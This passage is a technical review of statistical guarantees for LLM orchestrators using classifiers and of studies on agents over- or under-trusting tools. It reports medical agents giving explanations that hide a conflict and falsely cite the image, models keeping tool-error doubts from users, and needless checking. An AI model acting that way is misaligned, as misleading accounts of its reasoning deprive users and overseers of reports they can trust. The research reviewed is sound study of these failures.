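Developers can also measure the error rate of the whole system directly. They freeze the system, run it on labelled cases and count the mistakes. With 170 mistakes in 1,000 cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 19%, as long as new inputs are like the test cases. This is often the most useful figure, but measuring the error rate doesn't bring it down to a chosen target. To do that, developers need something they can adjust, such as how many labels the system returns or how many inputs it answers.

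### Returning several labels

A conformal prediction set is a list of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The calibration works as it does for sets of classifiers, with labels in their place. A score g(x, y) rates how plausible label y is for input x, held-out cases fix a threshold τ, and the set is

C(x) = {y : g(x, y) ≥ τ}, with P(y* ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α,

where y* is the true label. This probability is called coverage. Like a poor router, a poor score leaves the guarantee intact but makes the sets larger, as Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prune 'n Predict*.

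Suppose a classifier gives a file a 55% chance of being ransomware, 30% spyware, 10% adware and 5% benign, and the threshold is 20%. The set then contains ransomware and spyware. An analyst could work with both labels, but if an orchestrator must issue only one, the guarantee does not cover its choice.

Coverage of 95% is an average over all files, so sets with only one label can be right less than 95% of the time. Suppose half of all files get a single label and the other half get a set of every possible label, which always includes the correct one. The single labels can then be wrong 10% of the time while overall coverage is still 95%.

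### Asking again with fewer options

Vishwakarma and colleagues use prediction sets to improve a language model's single answer. In their method, CROQ, the model first scores every option in a multiple-choice question. Conformal calibration removes the implausible options, and the model answers again from those that remain. If none, one or all of the options remain, CROQ keeps the first answer.

They tested three small open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-9B) on three datasets, with 4, 10 or 15 options per question. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 27 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in eight. Nine of the gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was on a test of choosing the right tool from 15, where Llama-3 improved from 81.4% to 87.9%.

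The benefit depends on how many options the first step can remove. On that tool test, Llama-3's sets averaged two options. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, they averaged 10.6 of 15, and accuracy did not change. Scores trained to give smaller sets raised accuracy in 24 of the 27 combinations. With two labels, such as "malicious" and "benign", CROQ can do nothing, because any set is empty, has one option or has both.

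CROQ's guarantee does not cover the model's second answer. In Llama-3's best result, the set missed the right tool on 3.5% of requests, but the final answer was wrong on 12.1%. So on at least 8% of requests, the set included the right tool and the model chose another. The two-term bound applies here too, with options in place of classifiers.

A different model can supply the scores for the first step, so a specialised classifier could narrow the list of diagnoses and the orchestrator could use the patient's notes to choose among the rest. Vishwakarma and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would help only if the notes contained information that the classifier lacked.

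### Declining to answer

In selective classification, a system f comes with a selector g that decides whether to answer each input or abstain. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines the two quantities involved. One is the share of inputs that the system answers, P(g(x) = 1). Researchers call this coverage too, but "answer rate" avoids confusion with the coverage of prediction sets. The other is the selective risk, which for labels is the error rate among the answers it gives:

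R = P(f(x) ≠ y | g(x) = 1).

The selector usually answers when a confidence score passes a threshold. For example, a system might make 120 mistakes if it labelled all 1,000 files, 51 if it labelled the 850 it was most confident about, and 12 if it labelled only the top 600. The selective risk falls from 12% to 6% and then 2%, while 150 and then 400 files go to an analyst. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with the theory of this trade-off, which they worked out in 2010. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to neural networks, using the highest output probability as the score and choosing a threshold that met a target risk with high probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) has the same goal for language models, which is to accept as many answers as possible while keeping their error rate below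 a target.

The calibration rule for sets of classifiers can't be applied directly to the error rate among accepted answers. The rule requires misses to become rarer as the threshold rises, but the error rate among accepted answers can move either way. For example, a looser threshold might add 100 answers of which only one is wrong, which would lower the error rate if it was above 1%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a score that ranks answers well does not guarantee a particular error rate either.

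Developers can instead test particular thresholds. For each one, they count the accepted answers and the mistakes among them on held-out cases, then calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. To be 95% confident that this rate is below 5%, they need at least 59 accepted answers with no mistakes, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If they test five thresholds and keep their preferred one, each needs a stricter test, and the minimum rises to 90.

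Some methods limit a similar-looking quantity, the share of all inputs that the system both answers and gets wrong. This guarantee can be much weaker, because if a system answers only 20% of inputs, a 5% limit allows a quarter of its answers to be wrong.

For an orchestrator, f can be the entire system, including the language model's final judgement. Selective classification can then certify the label that people receive, which a certificate for the router cannot do. If the confidence score is poor, the system will abstain more often, perhaps on every case. The guarantee does not cover mistakes people make on the cases the system passes to them.

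### Guarantees relative to a reference model

All of these methods need cases with known correct labels, which are often scarce in medicine and security. Running a trusted but expensive model on more inputs is usually easier than obtaining more labels. PAC-efficient routing (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits how much worse a cheaper system may perform than such a reference model.

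In *PAC Reasoning* (2025), a fast language model answers first. If its uncertainty is below a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise a slower model, which reasons at length, takes over. Let R be the average loss of this combination relative to using the slow model every time. The guarantee is

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where ε is the loss that developers will tolerate and α is the chance that an unlucky calibration set produces a threshold that breaks the limit.

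To find the threshold, developers fix a list of candidates in advance and test them from lowest to highest. A threshold of 0 sends everything to the slow model and loses nothing. Each higher threshold lets the fast model answer more often, and for each one the developers calculate an upper confidence limit on R. They stop at the first threshold whose limit exceeds ε and use the one before it. The tests don't have to be stricter, as they do when picking a favourite from five, because the true loss never falls as the threshold rises. Developers can therefore choose an unsafe threshold only if they wrongly pass the first unsafe one.

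The main experiments used two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the tolerance was 3% and the loss averaged 2.1%. The system called the slow model on 21% of problems and generated 38% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that users are billed for). A learned router without a guarantee saved 75% of tokens, but its 4.4% loss exceeded the tolerance.

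A loss in that test was a problem that the slow model solved and the combined system got wrong. The system's real error rate is therefore at most the slow model's error rate plus ε. If the slow model is wrong on 10% of inputs and ε is 3%, the limit is 13%. The same bound holds if a loss is any disagreement between the two, and calibration then needs no correct labels. But measuring the slow model's error rate still requires them.

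*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a calibration set. Its router adjusts its threshold while in use, but it can measure a loss only when it calls the slow model. It therefore calls that model on a small random share of queries even when the fast model appears confident, and gives extra weight to any disagreements it finds there. For each candidate threshold, the router keeps a score, like a gambler's stake, that starts at 1, grows slightly after each query with no observed disagreement and usually shrinks after a disagreement. If a threshold is unsafe, its score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence of safety. This limit applies over the whole run, so the guarantee holds at all times at once. A second version covers inputs that change over time. On one dataset with a tolerance of 8%, the router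 sent only 19% of queries to the slow model.

#### Guarantees for groups

An average loss, like the average all-miss risk, can be low even when the system does badly on one group of inputs. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models*, calibrate a separate threshold for each group, such as each subject area in MATH-500. With a 5% tolerance, their method kept the loss within the limit for every group, while a single threshold did not.

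This guarantee cannot usefully extend to every input. *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* (Zeng and Jing, 2025) proves that a router meeting it on every input could use the fast model with probability at most α on almost every input where the fast model's loss is too high. The router would have to recognise nearly all of those inputs in advance, and without further assumptions it could do so safely only by calling the slow model almost every time. Developers can obtain guarantees for groups of inputs they define beforehand, provided each group is common enough. The safety margin in Zeng and Jing's method depends on the number of calibration cases multiplied by the group's share of inputs, so a group that makes up 1% of inputs needs roughly ten times as much data as one that makes up 10%.

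The router also has to identify which group an input belongs to. It can read the hospital or the type of scanner from the record, but a patient's disease is the label to be predicted. For a rare disease, developers could apply the strictest group's threshold to everyone, as with rare malicious files.

### Agreement is not correctness

Rida's *TRACER*, which is unrelated to the tool-selection paper of the same name, reverses the usual arrangement by training a small classifier to take over from a language model. The classifier learns from the logged labels that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives to customer messages. A second small model estimates whether the classifier will agree with Claude on a given message, and the system sends the message to Claude if agreement seems unlikely. Each new version goes live only if it passes a "parity gate" by agreeing with Claude often enough on a set-aside sample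 of logged cases.

With a 95% target on Banking77, which has 77 types of banking request, the classifier handled 83.2% of messages and agreed with Claude on 95.9% of those. Claude was right only 81.0% of the time and the combined system 81.6%, so some of the disagreements were improvements. The system's accuracy can differ from Claude's by no more than the share of all messages on which they disagree, which here was about 3.4%.

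A classifier trained this way also learns the reference model's mistakes. On CLINC150, a similar dataset with 150 labels, Claude produced seven labels that were not on the list, and the classifier learned to use them.

The gate correctly blocked every classifier on MNLI, a sentence-comparison task of the kind Kohli gave to nine language models. None of the candidates could learn the task from the numerical summaries of the text they received. But the gate does not provide a statistical guarantee, because it compares the measured agreement with the target without a margin for sampling error. On CLINC150, a classifier passed with 95.2% agreement but reached only 93.0% on test messages. The test messages may have been slightly harder, since Claude was also less accurate on them than on the training messages. An upper confidence limit on disagreement, as in *PAC Reasoning*, would make the gate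 stricter but would not protect against a change in the messages.

### Why reliable steps do not make a reliable run

The guarantees above treat each input as one decision, whereas an agent makes a series of them. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin toss to show why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the whole run. Suppose a run has two steps that must both succeed, and each succeeds half the time. An agent that reports 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two figures gives a 25% chance that the run succeeds. But if both steps depend on the same toss, the run succeeds half the time when both need heads, and never when one needs heads and the other tails.

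For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each of two steps is right 90% of the time and the steps are independent, the run is right 81% of the time. Depending on the correlation between the steps, that figure could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. With more than two steps, pairwise correlations are not enough to determine it, for the same reason that they cannot determine a pool's co-failure rate.

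The steps of a run are not exchangeable, which is a further problem for conformal methods, as it was for StepGate. For example, developers might calibrate a second detector on the files that a first detector passes along. If they later tighten the first detector's threshold, a different mix of files reaches the second detector, and its calibration no longer applies.

The agent's stated confidence does not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all points in a run also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

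### Bounding the error of a whole run

If the number of steps K is fixed, developers can keep the chance of any failure in a run to at most α by limiting each step's failure rate to α/K. This works however the steps depend on each other, because the chance that at least one step fails is no more than the sum of their individual failure rates.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this on two-stage intrusion detection. The first stage classified network traffic, the second identified the kind of attack, and each returned a prediction set. With six open-weight language models, two datasets and a 90% target, both sets contained the right label 92.7% of the time on average. Adding steps makes the prediction sets larger and sends more cases to analysts, because the steps share one error budget. If three steps split a 10% budget equally,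 each gets 3.3%.

Dividing the error budget between stages is stricter than necessary when they tend to fail on the same inputs. If each of two stages fails on 5% of inputs and both fail together on 3%, at least one fails on 5 + 5 − 3 = 7%, not 10%. Shared errors therefore help a chain, where any one failure spoils the run, although they weaken a pool of classifiers that vote on the same label. To use this overlap, developers must check both stages on the same cases. With a large enough sample, Li obtained a bound 13.7% tighter than simple division, but the result was worse when the sample was too small.

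*PASC* (2026) calibrates all the stages together, so it doesn't have to divide the error budget among them. Each stage gives the true label a score for how implausible it is, and for each calibration case the method keeps only the highest of these scores. A threshold high enough for that score is high enough for the others, so one ordinary conformal calibration covers the whole chain. This requires every stage's scores on the same cases, which an outside company may not provide.

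An agent that chooses its own steps has no fixed chain to divide up, so *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) calibrates on whole runs, as Younesi also suggests. The steps may depend on each other in any way, as long as whole runs are exchangeable. The system gives each step a risk score between 0 and 1 and combines the scores with the formula that CopRoute uses for its estimates. For example, step scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 give a run score of 0.32. If the run's score is below a calibrated threshold, the system accepts the result. Otherwise it abstains, tries again or calls in a person. Because the basic rule applies the threshold only after the run has ended, changing the threshold cannot change what the agent did. This removes the problem of an orchestrator calling different classifiers under different thresholds, but it means that the agent finishes some runs only for the system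 to discard them.

The theorem limits the share of all runs that are both accepted and contain a failure, so the failure rate among accepted runs can be higher. Opoku and Banahene also count a run as a failure if a tool or search went wrong but the final answer was right. They argue that checking only final answers would miss these failures. This matters if someone will rely on the agent's evidence or explanation. To certify the label alone, developers can count only wrong labels as failures. They would run the frozen agent on a few hundred labelled patients or files, record a confidence score for each and whether its label was right, and use selective classification to choose a confidence threshold.

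*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that certifies the longest opening stretch of a model's reasoning in which every step's risk score stays below a threshold. At a 5% risk of including an error, the method kept 82% of the steps on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78% for accepting or rejecting whole solutions, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. An orchestrator could use this to keep its first few tool calls and hand the rest to a person. The label comes last, so the certificate covers it only when the method keeps the entire run.

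Other bounds need no threshold. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proves that information distortion grows in proportion to the number of tool calls, T, with random deviations of order √T. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, returning to the original information about every nine steps was enough to control the distortion. The distortion measure combines matching facts with similarity in meaning, so it does not translate directly into a rate of wrong labels.

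Treating runs as single cases does not protect against new kinds of input. When Li used a classifier calibrated on one dataset to label traffic from the other, its prediction sets never contained the right label in any of the 12 tests. The classifier's top answer was still right up to 78% of the time, so checking accuracy alone could have missed the failure. But between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, which software can detect without the correct labels. An orchestrator that starts to receive empty sets should stop issuing labels until developers have recalibrated the classifier.

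## Does the orchestrator judge its tools' answers or repeat them?

Most orchestrators tested so far repeat their tools' answers too readily. A small open-weight model with a classifier as its tool gave the classifier's label on about 98% of inputs, and four large commercial models adopted corrupted search results about half the time. Models trained to solve mathematics problems with code have the opposite fault and often ignore correct results. Instructing an orchestrator to check its tools' answers helps only a little. Training it on cases where its classifiers disagree has worked better, but so far only on chest X-rays.

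### An agent that copies its classifier

The most direct test used a language model with a single narrow classifier. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, took a network of 169,000 scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to assign each paper to one of 40 subject areas. Their classifier was a graph neural network, a model that labels a paper using information about the papers linked to it. They trained it, froze it and compared four arrangements:

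- an agent that could call the classifier
- an agent that could look up the known subjects of up to ten linked papers
- the classifier alone
- an agent with no tools, working only from the title and abstract

The table shows accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. The rows group papers by the share of linked papers that have the same subject. The last column gives the accuracy of an oracle that picks the best of the three agents' answers for each paper.

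| Linked papers with the same subject | Agent with classifier | Classifier alone | Agent with lookup | Agent without tools | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 30% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% |

The first two columns are almost identical because the agent gave the classifier's label on 97.6% to 99.2% of papers, depending on the group. Its answers matched those it gave without the tool on only 17% to 37% of papers.

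The agent could have looked for signs of error by requesting the classifier's anomaly score. According to the prompt, a high score meant the label was more likely to be wrong. The agent could make up to six calls, but on 83% of papers it made exactly one, to get the label. Because the prompt also included an instruction to consult the tools before answering, the study shows what the agent did with the classifier's answer, but not whether it would have called the classifier unprompted.

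Copying was a reasonable policy for this agent. The classifier was much more accurate than the agent's own reasoning in every group, and an agent that cannot tell when such a classifier is wrong does best to repeat its answers. Agents that deferred less did worse. Qwen2.5-1.5B agreed with the classifier on about 60% of papers and was 12 to 28 points less accurate than the classifier. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B agreed with it on 53% and 60% of papers and scored 32% and 36%, compared with 49% for the classifier.

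Wang and Vemuri conclude that stronger models defer more. Average agreement with the tool rose from 60% with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% with 3 billion and 98% with 7 billion, while the 0.5-billion model could hardly call the tool. This is weak evidence for a general trend, since nearly all the rise came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and even the largest model is small by current standards. Mistral and OLMo copied less despite being about the same size as the largest Qwen model, so near-total copying seems to be partly a trait of the Qwen family. The original prompts were in Chinese, but Qwen copied just as much with English ones.

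#### What the copying cost

With the larger model, the oracle beat the copying agent by 12, 18 and 22 points in the three groups, compared with 9, 18 and 12 points with the 3-billion-parameter model. Only the third group's increase, from 12 to 22 points, was statistically clear. That gap grew because the larger model used the lookup tool better, while the copying agent stayed at the classifier's level.

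These gaps overstate what the agent gave up, both because the oracle had the benefit of hindsight and because the agent with the classifier had no access to the lookup tool, which belonged to a separate setup. The gaps are better read as an upper limit on what a system with both tools could gain. On a second network, of Wikipedia articles about computer science, agreement was 96% to 100% and the gap ranged from 3 to 23 points.

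Wang and Vemuri then tried to close some of the gap with a gate, a rule outside the agent that decides which answer to use. It chose the lookup agent's answer when the known subjects of the linked papers mostly matched one another, and the classifier's otherwise. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% in the group with the most similar neighbours but fell from 29% to 18% in the group with the least similar. Overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. The gate checks whether a paper's neighbours match one another, but not whether they match the paper itself. If a paper on databases had only machine learning papers as neighbours, the gate would choose the lookup agent's answer, which would be wrong.

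A trained router with four inputs, including the classifier's confidence and the number of links, reached 49.6%. To test whether a better router could do more, Wang and Vemuri looked up the 31 most similar papers from other runs and used whichever option had worked best on them. This reached 53.7%, far below the oracle's 65.6%. Their two estimates of this kind recovered only a sixth to a third of the gap, which suggests that papers alike on all four inputs often need different choices. The anomaly score was not among the four, so these results do not show whether checking it would have helped.

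### When a tool returns a corrupted answer

A classifier's natural errors tend to fall on hard inputs, where the agent may have no better answer. To separate justified trust from overreliance, researchers can corrupt a tool's output on questions that the model can answer by itself. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, did this in September 2026 with 14 models and three tools:

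- For web search, they used 418 factual questions and had a language model rewrite the search results to support a plausible wrong answer. One set of results named Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one.
- For a sub-agent that summarises documents, they replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.
- For a code executor, they used 300 arithmetic problems and multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half of the problems they also flipped the sign.

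The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the corrupted content reached the final answer, out of those where the tool returned it. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
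| Summarising sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

People give models a search tool to supply facts that the models lack, so a high adoption rate is not a fault in itself. The override rate is better evidence of a problem, and for search it was above half even on facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II when they received corrupted results.

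Models differed most on arithmetic. Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of corrupted code results and Gemini 3.7 Flash 8.3%, while GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%, even though it solved 93.6% of the problems unaided. Larger models generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool. Models also adopted implausible answers less often. The rate fell to 12.6% when the search results gave the answer to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor.

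Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four larger commercial models:

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

Each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without it, so the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Sonnet's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. Stronger models have come out since, but these results are a reason to test them rather than assume the problem has gone away.

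An orchestrator of specialised classifiers will often know less about the input than its tools do. The closest case in the study is a reading test where agents answered multiple-choice questions about a long document that only the sub-agent had read. When the sub-agent's report supported a wrong option, agents chose that option 94.7% of the time. The override rate was 91.9%, but some of the answers agents gave up were probably lucky guesses, since they were right only 40% of the time without the report, with four options per question.

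### Would the agent do better with no tool?

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt and the agent's loop fixed and changed only whether the tool returned correct evidence, no evidence or misleading evidence. The comparison between misleading evidence and no evidence matters for deciding whether to use a tool at all.

| Task and measure | Model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
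|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several facts (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions needing several facts (F1) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims (accuracy) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems (accuracy) | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

These figures give a rough idea of how reliable a tool has to be. Suppose the evidence is entirely misleading on a share m of questions and correct on the rest. On the first task, Qwen gains nothing from the tool once

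44.8(1 − m) + 4.7m = 22.3,

which gives m = 56%. For GPT-4o the break-even point is only 21%. A model that knows more has less to gain from a good tool and more to lose from a bad one, unless it also gets better at telling them apart. This may be why MedRAX, with all its tools, scored slightly below GPT-4o alone on SLAKE.

The damage was much smaller when the first search result was misleading but later ones were correct, with Qwen's F1 recovering to 39.1. An orchestrator could recover in the same way only by calling a different tool, because a deterministic classifier returns the same wrong label every time.

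### Doubts that do not reach the user

Agents often show signs of noticing that a tool's result is wrong. In the study by Yang and colleagues, most models made more tool calls when results were corrupted, especially with the code executor. Two Qwen reasoning models provide their full reasoning text. In runs where they adopted a corrupted code result, they noted some problem with it in their reasoning 88% to 96% of the time and wrote the correct value there 64% to 73% of the time. The first range is somewhat inflated because it includes remarks about rounding and formatting.

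The models rarely told users about these doubts. Across the search and code tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that contained corrupted content included a warning that the tool might be wrong. Without Muse Glimmer, which included a warning in about half of its corrupted search answers, the figure was 1.5%.

Medical agents' explanations can be misleading. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) had agents assess images, then gave them false findings. When an agent changed a correct answer to match the false finding, its explanation almost never mentioned a conflict. In at least two-thirds of these cases, the agent cited the image as the basis for its new answer, sometimes with visual details that contradicted its own earlier description of the image. A doctor reading only the final explanation would think the agent had examined the image and reached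 its own view.

Asking the agent the same question again may not expose the error either. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) measures how often answers are wrong but consistent. Injecting errors into the tool channel raised the share of such answers from 6% to 29% for a model answering in a single step, and from 5% to 38–44% for agents. A system that uses consistency as its confidence score would accept many of these answers instead of abstaining.

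Hesitant wording is not a reliable warning sign. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B used more hedging words at the first step of runs that later failed, but it still followed the misleading evidence.

### Prompts, labels and extra training

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models: to compare tool results with the model's own knowledge, to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and to disclose conflicts to the user. The table shows accuracy when the tool is correct and the adoption rate when it is corrupted.

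| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

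The comparing instruction reduced adoption most for search and summaries, but it also made models reject good results. For search, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the tool was right and adoption by 7.8 points when the tool was wrong. Even if every avoided error became a correct answer, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only if the tool was wrong more than about 30% of the time. Verifying caused no such loss on average, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. For an orchestrator, verifying would mean consulting a second classifier.

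Labels on the search results had little effect. Marking corrupted results as having low reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, even though the prompt told the models to take the labels into account. Numerical scores had even less effect, with adoption at 71.5% for a reliability score of 0.10 and 73.7% for a score of 0.95. If orchestrators treat a classifier's confidence in the same way, showing them "0.62" instead of "0.95" will not make them much more cautious. It would be safer to have software apply a calibrated threshold than to let the language model interpret the number.

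Further training did not reliably help models resist corrupted search results. Yang and colleagues trained three open-weight models on examples of such resistance, but two of them then adopted the corrupted results more often, in one case 78.6% of the time, up from 68.8%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, lowered adoption for all three, but by only 1.1 to 4.7 percentage points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers lowered it for only one.

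In the same study, a simple classifier could distinguish correct from corrupted code results almost perfectly using only the models' internal activations. Shifting the activations in the direction associated with corruption generally made the models adopt the tool's results less often, but strong shifts also lowered accuracy when the tool was right. The information needed to reject a bad result can therefore be present inside the model without affecting its answer.

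Even a perfect detector of bad results has limited value if the agent has no other good source. Zhang and colleagues tested a check that repeats a query and rejects inconsistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B and heavy corruption, the check rejected nearly all the bad evidence, but the final answers improved only modestly because the agent then relied on its own knowledge. With Llama-3.1-8B, the check made the final answers worse. An orchestrator that rejects a classifier's label and has no other good source should abstain instead of guessing.

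### When agents ignore correct tools

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, found the opposite problem in open-weight models trained to solve mathematics problems by reasoning and running code. In one example, the code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18 based on its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues used a language model to review more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the incorrect solutions, the solver's reasoning conflicted with the code's result, and in more than half of these conflicts the solver kept its own answer.

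The model was sometimes right to reject the code's result, because it had written the code itself and could have made a mistake. But for every model and dataset examined, in at least 15% of the errors the code's result was correct and the model ignored it. For a model that solves 55% of problems, 15% of errors is about 7% of all problems.

The proposed remedy, ATTC, estimates how confident the model was when it wrote the code. It computes the geometric mean of the highest probability the model assigned at each token. A few uncertain tokens lower this mean more than they lower an ordinary average. For probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, the geometric mean is 0.73, while the ordinary average is 0.79. If the score passes a threshold, ATTC inserts an instruction to accept the result. Otherwise it inserts an instruction to reconsider the whole solution. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose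 by 4.1 to 7.5 points for the eight models tested.

This score would not transfer directly to an orchestrator of classifiers, because a valid request for a scan is weak evidence that the classifier will read the scan correctly. The classifier's own calibrated confidence would be the natural replacement.

Medical agents can ignore good results too. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) describes an agent that obtained a nearly correct outline of a lung lesion, discarded it, and later built a new outline around an incorrect point it had chosen itself.

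### Do tool calls help more often than they harm?

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual tool calls helped or harmed an agent that answers questions about images, which its final accuracy does not show. The agent used Qwen3-VL-30B and six tools, such as text recognition and object detection, and had to choose an answer immediately before and after each call. Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% changed a wrong answer to a right one, 9.9% changed a right answer to a wrong one, and 78.3% did not change whether the answer was right. Some of the calls with no immediate effect may have helped later.

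Part of the harm comes from the agent trusting tools that are wrong. In a sample of calls where the tool was wrong and the agent had been right, the agent switched to a wrong answer 13.9% of the time, although the automatic judgements behind this figure were noisy. In a controlled test, the agent's average probability of saying that a visible object was present fell from 99% to 14% when a message falsely reported that the detector had not found it. A prompt telling the agent to distrust tools that contradict the image raised that probability only to 46%.

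Liu and colleagues therefore tried to block unhelpful calls with a gate, a small statistical model that uses the conversation so far and the proposed call to decide whether to run it. When trained on the same kinds of questions as the test, the gate cut calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question and raised accuracy from 70.8% to 72.5%. When trained on other questions, it saved about as many calls but left accuracy nearly unchanged. A version given only the proposed tool's name reached 72.1%, so learning which tools were rarely worth calling accounted for much of the benefit.

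Asking the agent itself to judge whether each call was worthwhile more than doubled the number of calls and lowered accuracy to 60.0%.

With the larger Qwen3-VL-235B, the gate removed 85% of calls without reducing average accuracy, which suggests that these tools were of little use to that model. But a specialised classifier can supply information that the orchestrator cannot get any other way, so blocking its calls could be much more harmful.

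### Why some agents defer and others do not

Whether a model judges a tool's answer or repeats it depends partly on what the model already knows. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted corrupted search results more often for facts that change quickly, and false summaries more often for papers published after the models' training. The models also adopted more errors in exponentiation and logarithms than in addition. A general language model usually knows little about raw network traffic or the fine detail of a scan, so an orchestrator of narrow classifiers will probably defer to them heavily.

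The task may also affect whether the model has formed an answer before the tool responds. The mathematics models reason at length before they run code, so they may already be committed to a result, whereas the graph agent usually requested a label straight away. This remains a guess, because none of these studies varied only the order of reasoning and tool use.

A model that resists false statements from a user may accept the same statements from a tool. When Yang and colleagues presented corrupted arithmetic results as tool outputs, six models adopted 40.2% of them. The rate fell to 1.8% when the same numbers came from the user and 3.8% when they appeared as background text. There was no such drop for search results and summaries. The arithmetic prompt had told agents to use the code executor, and the models' access to tools also differed between conditions, so the label "tool output" may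 not fully explain the difference.

Models can weigh reliability much better when they have the relevant numbers. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions, such as whether to delegate, check or take over. Each scenario gives the rules for the partner's performance and the cost of every action, so the best choice can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice 99.0% of the time on average, and the six other models did so between 80.9% and 93.2% of the time.

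The weaker results came from unnecessary checking as well as too much trust. In 32 scenarios where checking first was not worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to check in 29. The same model adopted 59.3% of corrupted search results, so a model can check too much in one setting and too little in another. Supplying the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states did not clearly help. It fixed six of Claude Haiku 4.5's eight errors on one set of decisions but introduced five new ones.

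The scenarios involved no real tools, and real orchestrators rarely have such complete information, because a classifier's reliability varies with the input and this variation may not have been measured. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that a strong model can use reliability figures well, so developers have reason to measure and supply them.

### Training an orchestrator to know its classifiers

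An orchestrator can also learn from experience how far to trust each tool. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) used reinforcement learning to train TEA-CXA, a chest X-ray agent. Its orchestrator is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its two tools are medical visual question-answering models. During training, they prompted the agent to pick one tool at random to trust when the tools disagreed. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus small bonuses for the right format. Over many attempts, it could learn which tool was better for which kind of question.

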